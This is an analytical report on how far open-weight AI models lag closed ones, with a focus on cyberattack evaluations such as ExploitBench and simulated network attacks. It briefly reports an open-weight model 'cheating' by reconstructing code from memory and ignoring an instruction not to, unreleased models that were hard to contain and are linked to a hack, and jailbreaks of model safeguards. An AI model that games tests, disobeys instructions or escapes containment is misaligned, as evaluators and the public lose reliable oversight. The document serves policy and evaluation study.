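The earlier dates are less certain. As scaling01 points out, the February version may not have been the one in the system card, and outsiders don't know when other companies' staff first used their models. The essay therefore counts its forward-looking gap of 8.6 months from April 7. The gap would be 9.9 months from February 24 and 6.5 months from June 9.

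The measured score gap is also too small when the best closed model is unreleased. On February 24 the best released closed model on ECI was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 156.6 points in Epoch AI's May data, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.5, with 148.2, a gap of 8.4 points. If Mythos Preview already had the 161 points that scaling01 estimates for it, the gap to the internal frontier was 12.8 points. At 14 points a year, that is 11 months instead of 7. The estimate is rough, because the February version may have been weaker and the interval around 161 runs from 158 to 166.

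### Both sides wait before release

Long delays between training and release are not new. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model. By Epoch AI's October method, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. That is about 21 months after GPT-4's training ended.

SemiAnalysis finds that open-weight models catch up faster in each era. One objection is that American companies might now spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, which would make recent catch-up times look too short. SemiAnalysis replies that GPT-4 was held back for longer than the 114 days between Mythos Preview's assumed end of training and Fable 5's release. That is a fair reply about the length of the delays, but a delay of a given length matters more when the gap is short. The 114 days are about three-quarters of the 4.8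 months that Kimi K2.6 took to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

Delays distort the lag only if they differ between the two sides. Suppose a closed developer waits c days between finishing a model and releasing it, and an open-weight developer waits o days. Then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + c − o.

If Moonshot finished Kimi K3.1 Pro 30 days before publishing its weights, the lag between the finished models was 148 + 114 − 30 = 232 days, or 7.6 months. If Moonshot had also waited 114 days, the lag would have been 148 days, the same as between the releases.

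Open-weight developers also delay releasing their models, though outsiders know only part of the delay. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, as Willison (2026) confirmed. Moonshot also lets hosting companies try its models before release, so training ends even earlier. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the gap. If that guess is right, the correction is much smaller than the full 114 days.

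### What the companies have not released

The internal frontier may now be far ahead of the public one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain in internal tests. The sources are anonymous and gave no scores, so nobody can convert "far more powerful" into a gap in months. The companies did not dispute the claim in their statements to Mills, and some of the evidence is public, including an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

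Indexes cannot count models that developers hold back. Epoch AI's May data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "Unreleased", with no ECI score. Epoch AI says unreleased models are one reason its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low.

For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI was able to include Mythos Preview, a model whose developer had restricted it because of its hacking skill. Mythos Preview beat the publicly available GPT-5.5 by 2 points on PortBench, which tests ordinary programming, and by more than 16 on the hacking test ExploitBench. Leaving out Mythos Preview would barely change the measured gap in ordinary programming, but it would hide much of the gap in cyberattack.

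When Kimi K3 appeared in July, scaling01 argued that the apparent catch-up came mostly from American companies holding back their best models. He assumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. Both came out in September, which fits the argument but doesn't prove that they were ready in July.

According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did this, the best public closed models would stop improving, and open-weight models would eventually catch up on every index. The measured gap would then be zero because closed developers had stopped releasing models, even if their internal lead was growing.

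### Which frontier to compare with

The best publicly available models are the right comparison for buyers, who can't buy unreleased ones. They are also the right comparison for judging how much an open-weight release adds to the help criminals can already get.

A defender's preparation time, as AISI calls it, starts when that defender gets access. It began on April 7 for Anthropic's partners and on June 9 for other companies, so they had two months less to prepare.

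The internal frontier matters for comparing the technical progress of companies or countries, because developers' own staff use the strongest models in their research. Measuring the lag between released models also leaves out the risk of accidents from unreleased ones. Mills attributes several serious incidents to such models, including a hack of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights.

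### Faulty hosting

A closed model usually runs on servers that its developer set up or approved for it. Many companies host the leading open-weight models, and some make mistakes. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the AIME mathematics competition 32 times at each of 11 hosts. The model scored 93.3% at six hosts, but 83.3% at Amazon, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI (Willison 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

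CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which helps to explain its score. Azure was using an old version of the serving software that ignored the request for high reasoning effort, so the model answered every question at medium effort. Azure fixed the fault within days and then scored 93.3%.

Going from 80% to 93.3% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.5. On CAISI's scale that is about 220 points, nearly half of GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. An evaluator who used Azure that week would have wrongly attributed the lower score to the model.

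Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes odd benchmark scores that users reported after Kimi K2 Thinking came out. Many users had the wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. Moonshot then compared its own service with outside hosts and found widespread differences.

Moonshot earns money from its own service, so it has a reason to find fault with other hosts. But its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an outside evaluator, Andon Labs, which also found the official service much better at tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Agents make many of these calls in a row, so a small fault in how the host handles them can ruin a long task.

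METR tests open-weight models through outside hosts, so a subtle fault at a host could lower its time horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking and make the estimated lag of about eight months too long. Epoch AI's data also include runs of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models at outside hosts such as Fireworks and Together.

### Reduced precision

Hosts often round a model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. Most developers train in 16-bit numbers or publish weights in that format, but a host may store them in 8 or 4 bits. Engineers from 15 organisations tested the effect on the open-weight Apertus 1.5 models before their release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that 8-bit versions lost almost nothing, but one 4-bit format, used in part of the 8-billion-parameter model, made it produce invalid numbers instead of predictions.

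Evaluators don't always know which version of a model they are testing. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve versions at 8-bit or lower precision without disclosing it. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a check that sends the same prompts to a host and a trusted reference copy, then measures how far the answers diverge. In a test with 2,000 prompts, five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B differed substantially. Some of the difference may be harmless, since formatting the conversation differently also changes the answers.

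The usual size of the loss is still unknown. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same model differed in how much text they accepted, which interfaces they supported and how they reported errors. A shorter text limit would hurt most on long agent tasks. But Li and colleagues did not measure answer quality, and the Apertus team, which timed its model at five hosts, could not compare quality between them either.

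CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself and used an 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. One of them, AIME 2026, was well suited to catching faults, because Azure's fault had shown up on the 2025 edition and Moonshot AI uses that edition to catch memory and rounding faults that don't show up in short tests.

### Prompts and budgets

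The Z.ai prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10% asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and gives no advice on mathematics. GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on CAISI's three mathematics tests with the prompt, so it would have averaged roughly 87 to 92% without it. At those averages, the odds of a correct answer were three to five times higher with the prompt. CAISI mentions a special prompt only for mathematics, but an equally helpful one might exist for other fields.

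On the French comparison site, open-weight models at first ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Closed models usually had one. *compar:IA* notes that this may have put open-weight models at a disadvantage, and that one of them, Chocolatine, needed its own system prompt to perform comparably.

A token budget favours models that work concisely. CAISI counts each output token in full, plus 23% of each new input token and 2% of all input tokens, including text the model rereads at each turn. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 tokens of new text and takes in 20 million input tokens in total. It uses 200,000 + 69,000 + 400,000 = 669,000 weighted tokens, about two-thirds of the one-million budget for a PortBench task. Rereading accounts for more than half of the tokens used. A model that needs more turns can therefore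 run out of budget on a task it would eventually have solved.

In AISI's tests, the token budget made little difference to the lag. On its short cyberattack tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts with up to 2.5 million tokens each. When it raised the limit to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

Equal token budgets can cost different amounts of money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. V4 Pro could therefore make about 45 attempts for the cost of one by Opus 4.5. If it solved a harder task in 5% of independent attempts, it would have a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 45. The real benefit is smaller because models fail some tasks every time, and repeated attempts help only when the user can easily recognise a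 success, for example by running a program's tests. The cost difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 was much smaller, at $6.12 against $15.17.

### Generic harnesses

CAISI ran its agent tests with the basic agent from Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool. Using the same simple harness for all models makes the comparison consistent, but every model may perform below its best.

AISI thinks that its untuned set-up slightly underrates open-weight models, but scaling01 argues that the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. One reason scaling01 gives is that most benchmarks, because of cost and time, don't try to draw out a model's best performance, which on this view leaves more of closed models' ability unused. Neither source supports its claim with a measurement. To settle the question, an evaluator would need to spend equal effort improving the set-up for an open-weight and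 a closed model, and report both gains.

Scores can also shift between rounds of testing by the same institute. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of July 8, and 24% in the one that UK AISI and CAISI published on July 23. That 2.6-point difference is about a third of Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 in the later assessment.

SemiAnalysis ran open-weight models as users would have run them at release, with the serving software and hardware of the time and the developer's recommended settings. This shows what people could use on a given date, but not what the same weights can do now with better software.

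### Gains after release

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and the developer often does so first. In Epoch AI's May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 line rose from 140.6 ECI points in July 2025 to 145.6 with K2 Thinking, 148.2 with K2.5 and 151.6 with K2.6 in April 2026. DeepSeek's V3 line rose from 133.1 points in December 2024 to 146.5 with V3.2 a year later. Both lines gained about 14 points a year, the same rate as the closed frontier.

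Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2 took only about a quarter more computing power in total than V3, which suggests that most of the gain came from better training methods. That gain is a poor guide to how much a criminal group or a small company could improve an open-weight model, because they would not have DeepSeek's data, engineers or hardware.

Outside researchers' experiments in 2026 have mostly used small models, such as the 9-billion-parameter model that Tmax trained on command-line tasks. Their results may not carry over to a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is expensive even to run. Moonshot AI's set of hosting checks for the smaller Kimi K2.6 took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

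Better harnesses are cheaper than further training, and they also help closed models. Unlike an open-weight developer, however, a closed developer can withdraw a model or limit its use when someone finds a dangerous way to improve it. A lag measured on release day therefore leaves out later gains, which matter most for skills that outsiders can train cheaply.

### Safeguards switched off

Government evaluators can test closed models without the system-level safeguards that stay on in the public versions. These safeguards are protections outside the model, such as filters that detect and block dangerous requests. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with them disabled, and UK AISI and CAISI did the same with the American models they compared with Kimi K3.

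The results show what the closed models can do, which is the right basis for measuring a lag in capability. But they overstate what an ordinary customer can get from a closed model in cybersecurity and biology. A would-be attacker may have to choose between a stronger closed model that blocks the request and a weaker open-weight one that doesn't. For that person, the practical gap may be much smaller than the gap in capability, and the open-weight model may even be more useful. In CAISI's separate safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 did not refuse to continue on any of ten exploit-writing tasks.

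Evaluators who can use only the public service may instead underestimate the gap. If a filter blocks a closed model during a cybersecurity test, the model scores below its ability.

CAISI tested all models with their refusal training in place. Refusals could in principle have lowered the open-weight scores, and an attacker could avoid them by using a version of the model with that training removed. The effect was small in AISI's tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeated attempts.

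## The gap in cyberattack capability

Cyberattack is the one dangerous skill for which evaluators have repeatedly measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI estimate that the leading open-weight models of 2026 lag closed models by four to seven months. Most of their tests measure either exploit development (turning a flaw in a program into a working attack) or the ability to move step by step through a computer network towards a target.

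### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its July 2026 study because each might have been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattack when it came out. Both attempted 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The tasks have four levels based on the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten.

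GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has probably narrowed.

The match is least certain at the expert level, where a model's score comes from five attempts at each of eight tasks. For a model that succeeds about half the time, the standard error is 8 percentage points if all 40 attempts are independent, and 18 if the five attempts at each task either all succeed or all fail.

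AISI also tested models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack has 32 steps, starting once the attacker has gained access, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It stalled there and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The study doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. If it lost track, better general training for agents could shorten the lag without new hacking skill. An evaluator could test this by starting the model at step 12 with the earlier steps already done, much as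 Peng and colleagues propose for long tasks in general.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges, though the other ranges gave broadly similar results. Its ranges also have no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alert has no consequences for the attacker. Real defenses would hinder a clumsy attacker more than a careful one, so the gap could be larger or smaller on a well-defended network.

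At the developers' advertised prices, a full run with GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as one with Opus. AISI ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so AISI's actual costs may have differed.

The four-to-seven-month lag is backward-looking, so it leaves out the strongest closed models of the time. In April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyberattack skill that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether future open-weight models will make a similar jump.

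CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, a model four months older. Its cybersecurity scale combines ExploitBench, two older benchmarks and CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the hardest CTF-Archive puzzles, against 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 3.7 times GLM-5.2's. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was the strongest model, with odds of success 4.9 times GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.2 was far behind the leaders in score but only four months behind in time because the closed models' scores jumped during those four months.

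Security companies were more impressed. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. An executive at Armadin said the model could help an intruder chain attacks together as an elite human would. These are impressions rather than scores on fixed tasks, and "frontier-like" could well describe a model that is four months behind.

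Axios also reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks. But it did not refuse to build exploits when the request did not sound malicious.

### One model, three gaps

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack it reaches, from triggering a crash to running code of its own choosing. The last stage is the most severe because it lets an attacker take control of the target.

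| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was less than four months behind if the lag is measured from the first completion of The Last Ones by any model to the first by an open-weight model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 111 days before the date Moonshot set for publishing Kimi K3's weights.

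This measure tends to give short lags because a model can qualify with one lucky run. A model that completes the range 7% of the time has about an even chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. Kimi K3's single success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The gap is larger when measured by average progress. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps per run, 11.5 fewer than the leaders. Its complete run contributed 32 steps to its total, and its other nine runs averaged only about 15. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps, level with Opus 4.5, so Kimi K3 had passed a closed model that was eight months older. The institutes named no closed model that also averaged 17 steps, so their figures show only that the lag was under eight months.

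Kimi K3 had not reached the most severe outcome on any of the 41 flaws, so its lag on that outcome was still growing. Its 32% score on ExploitBench came entirely from earlier stages. If it could reach the most severe outcome on more than about 7% of such flaws, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing on all 41. The leading closed models succeeded on 49%, so their odds of success were probably at least 12 times Kimi K3's.

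Which gap matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who attacks many small companies can accept nine failures in ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access. Retrying helps less against a well-guarded target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. An attacker who wants to take over a victim's computer needs an exploit with the most severe outcome, since one that only crashes the browser is of little use.

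The Last Ones may soon be too easy a test for measuring the gap. Four publicly released closed models had solved it by the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, and AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to a successful attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the leading closed models in July, never solved it. All three are OpenAI models, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

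### What Z.ai claimed for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai had let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave selected security partners access first and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their models most capable of cyberattacks.

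Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it compared. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that this was more than double GLM-5.2's score. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also said that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects.

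Several outside tests support the claim about exploit development.

| Tester | Finding on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| CAISI (September) | The most capable open-weight model for cyberattack |
| Anthropic (September) | Can build complete exploits by itself, nearly as well as Mythos Preview |
| Irregular, a security research firm (October) | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, its best result for an open-weight model |
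| Japan's AI Safety Institute (October) | More than twice GLM-5.2's ability to develop exploits |
| Epoch AI (October) | The top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index |

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report CAISI's verdict alongside their own, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the comparison with Mythos Preview. The Japanese result, reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), agrees with Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score. Z.ai's figure of 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though the two set-ups may have differed. The leading American models had averaged 76% in July. GLM-5.3 was therefore about level with the closed frontier of April and well behind that of July.

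Irregular's result implies a longer lag. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. But the progression continued through closed models released in 2026, so eight months is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

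Z.ai bases its claim to have beaten the leading American models on CyberGym, which is weak evidence. GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 by only 0.7 points, and the benchmark was already close to saturation. Mythos Preview scored near the ceiling in the spring, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored lower than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

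Memory could also have raised GLM-5.3's score on a test of known flaws. Irregular gave the model open-source code into which testers had inserted flaws. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was there from the start. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

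In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did. An evaluator therefore can't remove the effect by adding a rule to the instructions.

The flaws found in real software are harder to interpret as a measure of the gap. Z.ai worked with Chinese universities and security companies, and no closed model searched the same 269 projects with the same budget. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview, but the two totals also depend on how many people searched, for how long, and in which software.

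A weakness of ExploitBench is that two models with equal scores may have done different things, because models can earn credits through bugs other than the intended one, although finding those bugs is also an attacking skill. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, an article on the site Noze, reports that the share of credits earned through the intended bug ranges from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model. Noze also gives Z.ai's result on ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, where GLM-5.3 solved 105 (12%) of the 869 tasks on a two-hour budget.

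### Epoch AI's cybersecurity index

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. In October, Barry used the index to put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that figure in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23. GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scores 165, and the closed leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution with some of the scores because they rest on only a few tests.

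The lag of six to seven months is measured to the date of Barry's estimate in mid-October, not to GLM-5.3's release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first closed model in this list to pass 160 points, 192 days (6.3 months) before that estimate. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about 4.7 months after the announcement. By this count, open-weight models took less than five months to match the models that score close to Mythos Preview on the index, though they did not quite match Mythos Preview itself.

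Epoch AI also tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit a common weakness in how companies update software. Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches all users, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

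Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026) add that the model worked without human help in a sandbox cut off from the internet. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, but think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. Such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

This experiment shows that an open-weight model has passed a practical threshold, but it does not measure a gap because it did not include closed models on the same task. Defenders may care more about this threshold than about the model's distance from the frontier, since a browser attack is just as effective even if a closed model could have built it sooner.

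*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level "by all measures" with little visible harm. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Lambert had concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. After a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks in October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

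Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. With the Firefox exploit, for example, the attacker still has to get a victim to visit a particular website. Visible harm is therefore a poor measure of the gap, since it also depends on how many criminals use the model and how quickly companies fix their software.

### Is the cyber gap longer than the general one?

CAISI's and Epoch AI's results seem to disagree on this.

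| Open-weight model | Lag in cyberattack | Lag in general capability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 5 months on short tasks (AISI) | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 4 months (CAISI, and AISI on short tasks); nearly 7 on the simulated network (AISI) | 6 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | 6 to 7 months in October (Epoch AI) | No separate estimate; Epoch AI's average for the leading open-weight models was 4 months from January to May |

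CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyberattack capability than overall. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber capability than in general capability, but most of that difference comes from how and when it measured the two.

The general figure of four months uses Epoch AI's 5% rule, while the strict rule gave six months. The October cyber figure seems to compare central scores, as the strict rule does. The general figure is also an average over five months, whereas the cyber figure describes one day, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

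Measuring the two lags on the same day by the same rule reverses their order. When Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on the general index in September, launched on July 16, it was 4.4 months behind the closed model just above it. By October 16, that lag had grown to 7.4 months, unless another open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3. Counted the same way, GLM-5.3's cyber lag was 6.3 months. Epoch AI's data therefore don't show that open-weight models are further behind in cyberattack capability than in general capability, and may show the opposite, as CAISI's do.

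The score gaps also look similar. In October, the closed leaders were 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on the cybersecurity index. On the general index they scored 169, about 12 points more than Kimi K3 did in September. A point may not mean the same thing on both indexes, so the comparison is rough.

Differences between the tests explain some of the remaining discrepancy. CAISI's cybersecurity scale uses four benchmarks, while its overall scale uses 15, including PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview. AISI's lag estimates for the same model differ by almost three months between short tasks and a long network attack, which is more than the difference between CAISI's two lags. For V4 Pro, the cyber and general estimates come from different institutes, so differences in how strictly they define a match could also matter.

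The spring jump in closed models affects the lag in cyberattack capability more than the lag in general capability. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the top closed score rose 8 points between GPT-5.4 in March and Mythos Preview in April, then only 6 more by October. According to jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend in cyberattack capability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On the general index, scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview is only about 3 points above GPT-5.4 Pro.

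When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it could have a short lag just by matching closed models from before the jump. After that, an open-weight model had to get past the jump to keep the lag short. A cyber lag measured in October could therefore be longer than one measured in June even if open-weight developers had been improving just as fast. Errors in GLM-5.3's score have little effect on the October lag, because the rise was so steep that any score between 157 and 165 corresponds to a date in March or April.

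Developers may also deliberately train a model less on hacking. If closed developers did this with their public models, open-weight models would look closer in cyberattack than in other fields. A rough check is to compare CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, which was newer and available to the public. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.2 times those of Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, 2.0 times on CTF-Archive and 2.6 times on the programming test PortBench. Opus 4.8 was no further behind in hacking than in programming, so these scores give no sign that Anthropic had held it back in cyberattack specifically.

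There is better evidence that extra training on cyberattack tasks can close the gap quickly. According to Noze's article, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from post-training. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. If the two scores are comparable, the odds of success rose 3.8-fold in two months. On CAISI's scale that is about 230 points, half of GPT-5.5's overall lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Part of GLM-5.2's lag in exploit development may therefore have come from too little training on such tasks, which a developer can fix much faster than it can build a stronger base model.

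## From a measured lag to a date for dangerous capabilities

People who worry about open-weight models usually want to know when a dangerous capability will become available, and a measured lag seems to give them a date. If closed models reached the capability on date D and open-weight models trail by L months, anyone will be able to download it by about D + L. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give the reasoning in *Beyond the Binary*, where they write that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a few months and that nobody can recall them after release. They also write that governments may notice a dangerous threshold only after somebody has released and misused a model that crosses it.

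The sum rests on four assumptions:

- The lag on general tests also holds for the dangerous skill.
- The time open-weight models took to match past closed models predicts the time they will need to match today's.
- Two models with the same average score are equally able to do the dangerous thing.
- D is the closed model's release date.

### Where the sum can go wrong

The lag differs between skills. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI report that put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. So a capability that closed models reached in January 2026 could appear in open-weight models at any time from June 2026 to November 2027. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in cyberattack skills. A developer can also train a dangerous skill directly, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3, or leave it out of training.

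The best argument for applying a general lag to dangerous skills is that most of them build on ordinary ones. A model that writes good exploits, for example, has to be a good programmer. The assumption that the general lag applies has held up fairly well for cyberattack skills, where the measured lags of four to seven months overlap with the general ones. In fields where nobody has measured the lag, using the general one is a guess.

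A backward-looking lag works as a forecast only if open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones did. scaling01's trend lines on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by 25 points a year for Anthropic, 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. Leaving out one model, Claude Mythos Preview, lowers Anthropic's rate to 18.1. On these trend lines, the forward-looking gaps are longer than the backward-looking ones.

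On the other hand, catching up may be easier than leading. scaling01 gives this as one reason for Chinese laboratories' fast progress, since they can see from frontier models which direction to take. Once Anthropic had announced that a model could build sophisticated exploits unaided, every other developer knew it was possible. A restricted release makes catching up harder, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. Nobody has measured how large these effects are.

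Two models with the same average score can still differ in the abilities that make a model dangerous. In a joint test by CAISI and the UK institute, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but all of that score came from the earlier stages of an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes the related point that one model can replace another for finding software flaws without replacing it for breaking into a network by itself.

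Averages and thresholds do often move together. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had similar scores on ExploitBench, and they were also close when Anthropic counted exploits. According to a Donweb blog post about Anthropic's warning and Interconnects' reply, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is well within the noise. An evaluator who wants a date for a dangerous capability should use counts like these and ignore partial credit.

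D and L must use the same kind of date. Most estimates of L run from one public release to another, so adding one to February 24, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, gives a date that is too early. Strictly, such a lag should be added to June 9, when the public got Fable 5, and a four-month lag then gives October 9. An estimate for the internal frontier can start from February, but then L must also be measured from the day closed developers finished their models.

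### Mythos Preview as a test case

Most discussions, including those by Fasano and colleagues and scaling01, measure the lag for Mythos Preview from its announcement on April 7. A lag of four months gives August 7, 2026, seven months gives November 7, and ten gives February 7, 2027. These three lags roughly span the estimates of general and cyberattack lags published this year.

When an open-weight model caught up depends on what counts as matching Mythos Preview.

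| Standard for matching Mythos Preview | Open-weight result | Time after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One complete attack on AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones | Kimi K3, weights out on July 27 | 3.6 months |
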